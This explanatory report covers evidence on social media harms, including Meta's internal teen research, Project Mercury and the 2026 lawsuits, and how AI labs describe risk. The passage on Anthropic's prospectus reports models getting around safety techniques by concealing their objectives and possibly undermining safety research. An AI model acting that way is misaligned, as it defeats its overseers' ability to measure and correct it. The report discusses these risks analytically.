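One possible explanation for the 2020 results is that the algorithm had already affected people before the researchers switched it off. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter. Some switched from a newest-first feed to the algorithm, and others switched the opposite way. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports that people who started using the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues, but those who stopped did not move back.

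The researchers found that this was likely because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This would explain why an experiment that only switches an algorithm off could miss its effect. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, contrasted the result with the Meta study. Her team had worked without X's involvement. However, they found no significant change in hostility between the parties, and X's algorithm in 2023 differed from Facebook's in 2020.

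The type of content may also matter. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension on the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. It moved posts expressing hostility to the other party, or contempt for democratic rules, up or down the feed. Within about a week, people's feelings towards the other party had shifted by around two points on a 100-point scale. Nyhan and colleagues had changed which sources people saw, but this reduced uncivil content only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of the feed. They might have found an effect if they had targeted hostile posts directly.

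All these experiments altered the feeds of individual volunteers and left everyone else's unchanged. If Facebook changed its algorithm for a whole country, politicians and publishers might change what they post in response, and no experiment on individuals can measure that. Nyhan and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of years of earlier use. For ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded content, but increasing it might polarise people even if reducing it does not make them less polarised. And they studied only Americans, who have many other sources of news.

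### Myanmar

Many people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively.

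Facebook did not dismiss the concern that its platform had contributed to violence in Myanmar. In November 2018 it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". It had also removed the accounts of senior military officers, including the army's commander-in-chief.

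Researchers know less about the effect of Facebook posts in Myanmar than in the United States. Nobody ran an experiment there, and nobody can say how many of the killings would have happened without Facebook. But the company's admission was about its own precautions, which outsiders could judge without knowing that number. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese, when the site already had millions of users in the country.

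## What did Meta say about harm to teenagers, and what did it know?

In March 2021, members of the US Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg about his company's plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. When asked about children's mental health, he said that in the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people "can have positive mental-health benefits". He was also asked whether the company had studied the app's effects on children, and he said he believed it had.

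Six months later the *Wall Street Journal* published some of that research. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that employees had carried out a "teen mental health deep dive" and follow-up studies, which they described in five presentations over 18 months. A 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited the work. The company, then called Facebook, took the name Meta in October 2021.

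| Date | Setting | Statement or finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Internal | A slide reads "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" |
| January 2020 | Meeting with an outsider | Instagram staff brief the psychologist Jonathan Haidt on their efforts to reduce bullying; Haidt says nobody suggested that internal research showed a problem |
| March 2020 | Internal | 32% of teenage girls say that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse |
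| 2020 | Internal | In an experiment called Project Mercury, people who leave Facebook for a week report less depression and anxiety |
| March 2021 | Congress | Zuckerberg mentions positive effects on mental health |
| May 2021 | Press | Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, says its effects on teenagers' well-being are probably "quite small" |
| August 2021 | Letter to senators | The company does not hand over its studies |
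| 30 September 2021 | Congress | Antigone Davis, head of safety, says the leaked research did not measure cause and effect |

Zuckerberg's answer was probably true, since some people benefit from talking to friends online, but he mentioned only his company's favourable findings. The slides did not clearly contradict Mosseri's claim about the size of the effect. The researchers thought that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others. They also warned that Instagram could send some teenagers towards eating disorders and depression, which could be true even if the overall effect was small.

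The August letter was the least helpful reply. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn had asked for the internal research. The company sent six pages that included none of it, and wrote that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time is "too much". It also said it kept its studies confidential to encourage frank discussion among employees. Researchers may write less candidly if they expect their slides to be made public, but the company could have released a summary of the findings instead. Mosseri later said it should find a way to do something like that.

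The documents also describe a product change that the company made partly for appearances. Teenagers had said in focus groups that the public count of "likes" on their photos made them anxious, so Instagram tested hiding it. Hiding the count did not improve their well-being. Executives still urged Zuckerberg to offer the option, because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. This comes close to safety-washing, although Mosseri publicly acknowledged that the feature did little to change how people felt.

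### How good was the leaked research?

Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, answered the *Journal* in a blog post, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). Her most important correction was that the "one in three" figure referred to girls who already said they had body image issues, not to all teenage girls. The company's own slide had left this out of its headline. Wells and colleagues had described the slide as summarising research about girls with such issues, but a reader could easily have missed that.

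Raychoudhury also pointed out that the survey had asked about twelve problems, and that on eleven of them, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram made things better than worse. She quoted figures for several of these problems, as did Davis (2021) in *Testimony of Antigone Davis*.

| Girls who reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
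| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% (by subtraction) |
| Body image issues | 22% | 45.5% | About one in three |

For suicidal thoughts and self-harm, both executives gave the first two figures and left out the third. More girls reported help than harm, but Meta had learned that roughly one in eight girls in this group thought its product was making things worse, which was good reason to investigate.

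The research had weaknesses. The finding that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression came from focus groups with only 40 participants, all chosen because they were struggling in some way. According to Michigan Public (2021), the widely reported figure of about 30 percent for body image was based on 150 respondents. With a sample that small, chance alone could produce a result anywhere from about 23 to 37 percent. Facebook noted in its annotations to the slides that the survey reached a non-random group of accounts, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, even 23 percent would be a lot of girls, so the small sample doesn't make the finding reassuring.

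A more basic weakness is that the researchers asked people what they thought Instagram had done to them. A girl may blame the app for a bad mood caused by a quarrel at school, or credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Raychoudhury was right that such answers do not measure cause and effect, but she also wrote that the data showed "Instagram helps many teens who are struggling", which is a causal claim based on the same answers.

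The two sides also used different denominators for suicidal thoughts. Wells and colleagues reported that among teenagers who had such thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury put the figure at about 1 percent of all the teenagers surveyed, and Davis told senators it was 0.5 percent, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook research shows company knew of Instagram harm to teens, senators say*. Of the about 22 million American teenagers who used Instagram each day, 0.5 percent would be 110,000 people. The survey is too weak to support that as an estimate, but it shows why citing a small percentage did little to address the concern.

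### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, an experiment in which people stopped using Facebook. An experiment can get closer to cause and effect than a survey. People who stayed off for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to Fast Company. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. The public learned of the project in November 2025 from a brief by school districts that were suing Meta.

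The plaintiffs quoted employees who objected, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). One researcher insisted that the study did show a "causal impact on social comparison", and another employee compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad". The plaintiffs allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

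Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its flawed method failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who have read that Facebook makes users miserable may expect to feel better after quitting, and may report feeling better for that reason alone. Drug trials deal with this by giving some patients a dummy pill, but this study had no equivalent because people know whether they have quit Facebook.

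This is a sound scientific objection, but it applies to almost every experiment in which people give up social media. Academics publish those experiments and discuss the problem. In 2020, a team that included Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow published one with a similar result, so the direction of Meta's finding would not have surprised specialists. If Meta's leaders thought the study was worthless, they may have believed that they could not quantify the harm. A candid answer to Congress would still have mentioned that the company had tried to measure it, what it had found, and why it distrusted the result.

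The evidence about Mercury is also limited. Lawyers for one side chose which messages to quote, and the reported result is about leaving Facebook, so it reveals little about teenagers on Instagram. The comparison with tobacco, or with ExxonMobil's private and public statements on climate, is imperfect. Exxon's scientists privately accepted much of what their field had concluded, whereas Meta's researchers had suggestive findings on a question that scientists still disputed.

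### What outside researchers found

Before the leak, the company's executives often cited studies from the Oxford Internet Institute. In the best known, *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States. They found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so knowing how much time a teenager spends on screens barely helps predict how happy they are. Regularly eating potatoes had a negative association with well-being that was nearly as strong.

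The psychologist Candice Odgers reached a similar conclusion from a study of about 2,100 young adolescents. The Association for Psychological Science reports that her team found little evidence that technology use was linked to lower well-being, apart from a small increase in behaviour problems. Odgers told NPR that decades of large studies on young people and media were "mostly null".

These studies mostly relied on teenagers' own estimates of their screen time, and an hour of messaging a friend could count the same as an hour of dieting videos. Przybylski complained to Wells and colleagues that "we can't study the active ingredient", because the companies held the data. In 2021 Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to its records of what they had seen on Instagram. So its executives were defending the app with research by people who lacked data the company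 itself was using.

Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge have argued for a much larger effect. They point out that the share of American teenage girls reporting a major depressive episode in the past year more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, as smartphones and social media became part of everyday life. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that time on phones also displaced sleep and time with friends. Haidt and Twenge object that Orben and Przybylski diluted the result by combining boys with girls and social media with other screen use. In 2022, Haidt, Twenge and their colleagues reanalysed the same surveys and found a clearly stronger link between social media and poor mental health among girls.

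A stronger correlation still doesn't show that time online makes girls unhappy, because unhappy girls may spend more time online. The timing is also at most suggestive, since many other things changed in those years, including how doctors screened for depression and how willing young people were to report it.

Experiments can establish whether social media use affects well-being, at least for the people who take part. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. A much larger experiment, published in 2025, was run during the 2020 presidential election as part of the same collaboration with Meta that altered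 people's feeds. Giving up Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.04. The effect of leaving Instagram seemed to be concentrated among women under 25, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, which is more likely to produce chance results.

Neither experiment included anyone under 18, and neither could test Haidt's main explanation for why quitting alone may do little good. A girl who leaves Instagram while her classmates stay may feel excluded, but she might be happier if they all left together. If so, experiments on individuals would underestimate the harm that social media does to a whole generation. The argument is plausible, but it also lets someone who believes in a large effect explain away small experimental results. Comparing schools or regions that restrict social media with ones that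 do not would be a better test.

In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health at the population level. But the committee also described ways in which the platforms can hurt some young people, and it recommended that companies give researchers better access to data.

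More recent reviews have not ended the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of cutting back on social media and found a small average improvement in well-being. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) looked only at trials of giving it up entirely and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. The two reviews covered different sets of studies, and an effect this small can easily appear in one set and not in the other. Most participants in such trials are adults, often university students, so the trials cannot fully answer the question about 13-year-olds.

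### How a small average can hide serious harm

If Instagram made five in every 100 teenagers more depressed by one standard deviation and did not affect the other 95, the average effect would be only 0.05 standard deviations, about what the 2020 experiment found for leaving Instagram. But each of those five, if typical before, would now be more depressed than about 84 percent of their peers. If 50 of the others also became less depressed by a tenth of a standard deviation each, the average effect would be zero.

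A small effect that is the same for everyone can also matter, because it causes serious problems in people who were already close to having them. If 10 percent of teenagers had symptoms severe enough to need treatment, and everyone's symptoms worsened by 0.1 standard deviations, the share would rise to 11.9 percent, assuming symptoms follow a bell curve. Among a million teenagers, 19,000 more would need treatment.

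These numbers are invented, and a small average effect is not evidence that a badly hurt minority exists. To find one, researchers would have to follow the same vulnerable teenagers over time, or run experiments large enough to analyse such teenagers separately. Angela Guarda, who directs the eating-disorders programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital, told Wells and colleagues that social media played a role in about half her patients' disorders. But she sees only people who are ill, so she cannot tell how common such cases are among all users, or how many of her patients would have become ill anyway.

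Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *Teens, Social Media, and Mental Health* describes social media as an "amplifier" that affects teenagers in different ways. One may lose sleep while another worries about her body. If that is right, Mosseri's estimate of a "quite small" effect could be accurate overall even if the harm to some teenagers, such as those with eating disorders, is serious. Mosseri conceded as much in 2021, when he said that some of the problems were not necessarily widespread "but their impact on people may be huge".

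### The court cases of 2026

Courts have since had to decide whether the platforms harmed particular people and whether Meta misled the public.

| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Amount | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury verdict on 24 March; judge's order on 6 August | $375 million, then a further $567 million | Meta has said it will appeal |
| Los Angeles, one young woman | Jury verdict on 25 March | $6 million, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube | Meta appealed in July; YouTube planned to |
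| States' case over teenagers | Settlement on 26 August | Up to $17.1 billion | A federal judge approved it the same day |
| New Mexico, privacy on Facebook | Jury verdict in September; judge's penalty on 21 October | $25 billion | Meta has said it will appeal |

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley, had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. A US law usually protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers argued that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling were defective by design. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the companies replied that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to abuse at home and to her therapist's notes, which did not mention social media. Google, which owns YouTube, also said that YouTube was a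 streaming platform and "not a social media site", but the jury had to judge features such as autoplay, which YouTube has.

Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, explain that jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, not whether the apps were the main cause of her depression and anxiety. The jury found that it was, that the companies knew their design was or was likely to be dangerous for minors, and that they had failed to give adequate warning. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be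 linked to a single app". That would answer a claim that Instagram was the only cause, but the jury had found that it played a substantial part.

The New Mexico case was mostly about sexual exploitation. State investigators had posed as children on Meta's platforms and recorded the solicitations they received. The jury found that Meta had violated state law by misleading consumers about how safe the platforms were. In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared psychological harm to children with a factory's pollution. He ordered Meta to limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month and to display warnings, but he set no deadline (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

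The largest agreement ended a trial eight days after it began. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and separately agreed to pay Texas more than $1 billion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the states over ten years, but that about 30 percent of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safeguards and make their own payments. CyberInsider puts the guaranteed minimum at $12.1 billion. The judge approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

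Under the settlement, teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a ban on showing them like counts, a change that did not improve well-being in Instagram's own test. Some of the other terms may be more useful. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's records, a court order will forbid Meta from misleading people about its safety features, and a new research foundation will receive data from users who consent. Przybylski asked for that kind of data access in 2021.

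Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and individuals and school districts can still sue, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes. The settlement also left open which of Meta's public statements were deceptive. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that neither side had identified the actual statements at issue, so she made no finding about them and told the states to list them before trial. Meta settled before a jury could consider the list.

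The $25 billion penalty concerned what Meta told users about their data, not teenagers' mental health. New Mexico had sued over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reported that jurors found more than 43 million violations of consumer law in Meta's statements about user data. Zuckerberg had written in 2010, for example, "You have control over how your information is shared." The same jurors rejected claims that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. According to *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026), state law allows up to $5,000 per violation, which would have come to $219 billion, but the judge reduced the amount. Meta could still get the number of violations cut on appeal.

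### What a verdict can establish

The Los Angeles jury decided that negligent design probably contributed to one woman's illness. It did not have to estimate whether Instagram makes the average teenager more depressed, and its verdict does not show that. The small average effects found in research do not show that the jury was wrong either, because an average over thousands of people cannot reveal what happened to one of them. A jury that has heard from one person's therapists and seen her records may know more about her case than any survey could, but it cannot observe how she would have been without the apps. Courts face the same difficulty in working out what harmed one person in lawsuits over chatbots.

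A company can break consumer law by overstating its product's safety even if the product does little harm on average, so a verdict of deception doesn't establish how harmful the product is. In a deception case, the internal slides matter as evidence of what the company knew, and their weakness as science matters less. A settlement is weaker evidence of deception or harm than a verdict is. Meta may have settled because it expected to lose, or because even a small chance of losing was too expensive. It had told the court that penalties in the states' case could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought very unlikely.

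Plaintiffs' lawyers had hoped that a series of test trials would show how different juries see the evidence. Two more young people were due to go to trial after Kaley, but they settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial was due to hear two more teenagers' claims in the autumn, but Meta settled with both by 30 October. Snap, which owns Snapchat and was the last remaining defendant, settled by 2 November, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported, so there was no second verdict.

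## How do frontier AI labs talk about safety and ethics?

Leaks and lawsuits let outsiders compare Meta's public statements with its internal research. Outsiders have seen far less of the internal discussion at frontier AI labs, so researchers have mostly studied what the labs publish. Labs write blog posts for customers and journalists, prospectuses for investors who can sue if misled, and draft bills for legislators. If a lab describes the same risk differently to each audience, it may be reframing the risk for at least one of them.

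### The words OpenAI uses

Wilfley and colleagues collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, along with 30 research publications. They grouped related words, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and recorded how often each of 75 groups appeared each year. They also read the texts that used "ethics" or a variant to see what OpenAI meant by it. The table gives some of their totals for the website. "Alignment" here usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

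| Word group | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a variant, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used "ethics" in the text. The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications, where 31 of 180 used it. Two of the three publications that used it most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues take this to suggest that academic partners give OpenAI a stronger reason to discuss ethics.

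The totals show which words OpenAI prefers, but they are a poor guide to the subjects it discusses. An article about whether a model treats job applicants of different races equally is about ethics even if the word never appears. Technical meanings can also distort the counts. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, more than in any other year, because researchers who train systems by trial and error use the word for the rule a system follows to choose its actions. Wilfley and colleagues noticed this by checking the phrases around the word. The totals are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so some of the growth since 2022 may reflect a larger volume of text. That would not explain why "safety" appeared about 100 times as often as "ethics" in 2024.

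Word counts are even weaker evidence of whether OpenAI treats people fairly or considers ethics when deciding what to release. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found "significant ethics washing", but they examined only what OpenAI wrote, and they call for research that compares such statements with technical practice. A company that hardly mentions ethics is also an odd example of ethics washing. "Safety-washing" would be the more natural charge, but critics would have to show that OpenAI's safety work falls short of its descriptions.

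### Responsibility without accountability

De and colleagues read a smaller set of documents more closely. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company. They then used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how writers use language to establish authority and what they leave out.

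De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies wrote a lot about responsibility and assigned some of it to almost everyone. Google wanted "concrete, context-specific guidance" from governments and civil society, but also placed companies "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". It warned that users of an AI system might place "more faith in its correctness than is warranted". The researchers could not tell from the documents who would face consequences if a model hurt somebody. Google discussed legal liability mainly to recommend that governments be cautious about changing it, warning that a bad law might "place unfair blame" or stifle innovation.

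OpenAI argues for releasing its systems gradually on the grounds that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a new system. This is true of many products and is a good reason to watch them carefully after release. But it also means that the public takes part in the testing, which makes it more important to settle in advance who pays if something goes wrong.

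The labs often compared their safety work with that of older industries. Anthropic, for example, pointed out that nuclear power stations have constant radiation monitoring and that new aircraft undergo long flight tests. Government regulators can also shut down a nuclear plant or ground an aircraft, but AI labs had no equivalent regulator when they made the comparison.

Another team might read the same documents differently. De and colleagues do not report how many of the 75 documents spread responsibility this way, and their sample, the top results of a web search, was not random. They also defined safety broadly, including equal access and transparency, so a company that used the word in a narrower engineering sense would appear to have left something out. Companies usually settle liability in contracts and in court, so its absence from a blog post is weak evidence of evasion. Some passages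 also fit poorly with the view that companies guard their own authority. Google, for example, wrote that letting companies decide on certain contentious uses of AI "would be undemocratic".

### What listed companies tell investors

Companies publicly traded in the United States must describe their most important risks in annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Shareholders can sue over false or misleadingly incomplete reports, and the SEC can bring its own cases. This should make companies more candid than in a blog post. However, a company is much more likely to get into trouble for omitting a risk that materialises than for including one that does not, so its lawyers also have an incentive to list every danger in general terms.

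In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business.

The researchers then read the relevant sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed American technology companies. The companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, such as the cost of complying with new laws or falling behind rivals. The technology companies tended to attribute societal harm to other people's misuse of AI. Meta, for instance, wrote that it might not have "insight into, or control over," what third parties do with the technology. None of the 50 companies disclosed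 a risk that AI would damage the environment or displace workers. Much of the language was vague, though the researchers had no systematic way to measure vagueness. The sample of 50 companies was also small.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines how often companies disclose a type of AI risk before it causes harm. From three public databases, the researchers gathered 9,001 incidents in which AI had contributed to harm. For 1,901 of them, a company that had provided or used the system had filed reports with the SEC both before and after the incident. The researchers sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk and looked for matches. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved before the incident and did not disclose it in its next report.

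Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk. That month, changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk and did not do so afterwards.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Company never disclosed the type of risk |
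|---|---|---|
| Failures, errors and attacks on AI systems | 796 | 33% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 64 | 97% |
| Concentration of power | 40 | 95% |
| Damage to the information people share | 65 | 100% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

The law helps to explain this pattern. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a product that fails can lose them customers or lead to lawsuits. Damage to public debate affects everyone a little and rarely gives any one person a claim against the company. Companies that left out these warnings therefore didn't necessarily break the law. The missing warnings also don't seem to be an accident of which companies had which incidents. When the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, 29 percent of these wider social harms would have had prior warnings by chance, compared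 with the 1 percent that actually did.

Risk disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents for which companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. This may overstate the progress, since a general sentence about inaccurate AI could count as disclosing the relevant risk. Even after an incident, companies usually described the risk to investors as hypothetical. They reported fewer than 2 percent of incidents, and only 1 percent led a company to revise an existing warning to reflect what had happened.

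Allmendinger and colleagues used language models for most of the sorting, although the main model's classifications closely matched a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. A larger limitation for studying frontier labs is that they had to leave out private companies, which did not file such reports. This excluded OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

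*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including web pages and ethics principles as well as annual reports. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 did not acknowledge any risk from AI. Thirteen of the 100 develop general-purpose AI, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of these 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals or values of the people who design or use it.

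None of the 100 companies acknowledged that AI might concentrate power, or that a race between developers might lead them to release unsafe systems. In an earlier survey by the same team, 272 experts had placed both among the risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030. Across all the risks, the severity of harm the experts expected had no clear relationship to the number of companies that acknowledged the risk. What a company writes about a risk may not reflect whether it manages that risk.

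These results complicate the impression that OpenAI's website gives. The large publicly listed developers acknowledged discrimination, a standard topic in AI ethics, far more often than misalignment, a central concern of AI safety. OpenAI may differ from them, or companies may discuss discrimination under the heading of safety. The two studies cannot settle this, because Wilfley and colleagues counted words, while Saeri and colleagues counted topics and included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic in their sample.

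### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic gave investors a detailed account of its risks in the prospectus for its initial public offering, published on 26 October 2026. The prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Length is weak evidence of candour, though, since Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not accused of endangering humanity, used 50,400 words.

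Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights some more specific admissions. Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Finally, it raised the possibility that AI would concentrate wealth and power, a risk that Saeri and colleagues had not found in the documents of any of the 100 largest listed companies.

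Much of this matches what Anthropic tells the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Supran and Oreskes found a gap between ExxonMobil's internal papers and its advertisements. No such gap appears here, but a prospectus is also a public document, and outsiders would need Anthropic's internal papers to make the same comparison.

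In its prospectus, Anthropic described some harms to other people mainly as risks to its own business. It mentioned the effect of data centres on land, water and power supplies because public opposition could lead to new rules or charges. It also warned that a serious accident with any lab's AI could cause a backlash that would hurt Anthropic's business. This is normal in a prospectus, which exists to tell investors how they could lose money, but even a very long list of such risks is not a full account of who else might be harmed.

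The same document was also meant to sell shares. In it, Anthropic's founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers", and Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways its main selling point. The warnings did not deter buyers. *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November and that the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading. Investors may still have taken the warnings seriously, because someone who considers a catastrophe possible but unlikely can expect to make money if it doesn't happen, and declining to buy a few shares would do almost nothing to prevent it.

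### What the labs ask of legislators

Frontier labs often say publicly that they want regulation. De and colleagues recall that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to regulate AI while testifying that the benefits of OpenAI's tools so far "vastly outweigh the risks". Anthropic urged governments to act promptly but wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", arguing that burdensome rules could discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. A company can support regulation in general and still oppose almost every specific rule, so its detailed requests are better evidence of what it wants than its general statements.

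Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American rules. They were studying regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests at the public's expense. Fifteen experts pointed to agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals.

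Agenda-setting can work through reframing, because a legislator who has accepted a company's definition of the problem will find the company's solution more natural. But the interviews record what 17 people had seen or believed, and the channel they mentioned most often may be the most visible rather than the most effective.

Outsiders got an unusually detailed look at one lab's requests on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms:

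- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test the labs' models periodically, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.
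- Labs could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- Federal law would override some state laws on AI.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to prove its case in court before blocking a model.

Anthropic's draft bill angered many advocates of AI safety. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and argued that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today. Hashim also feared that passing a weak law would leave Congress unwilling to pass a stronger one.

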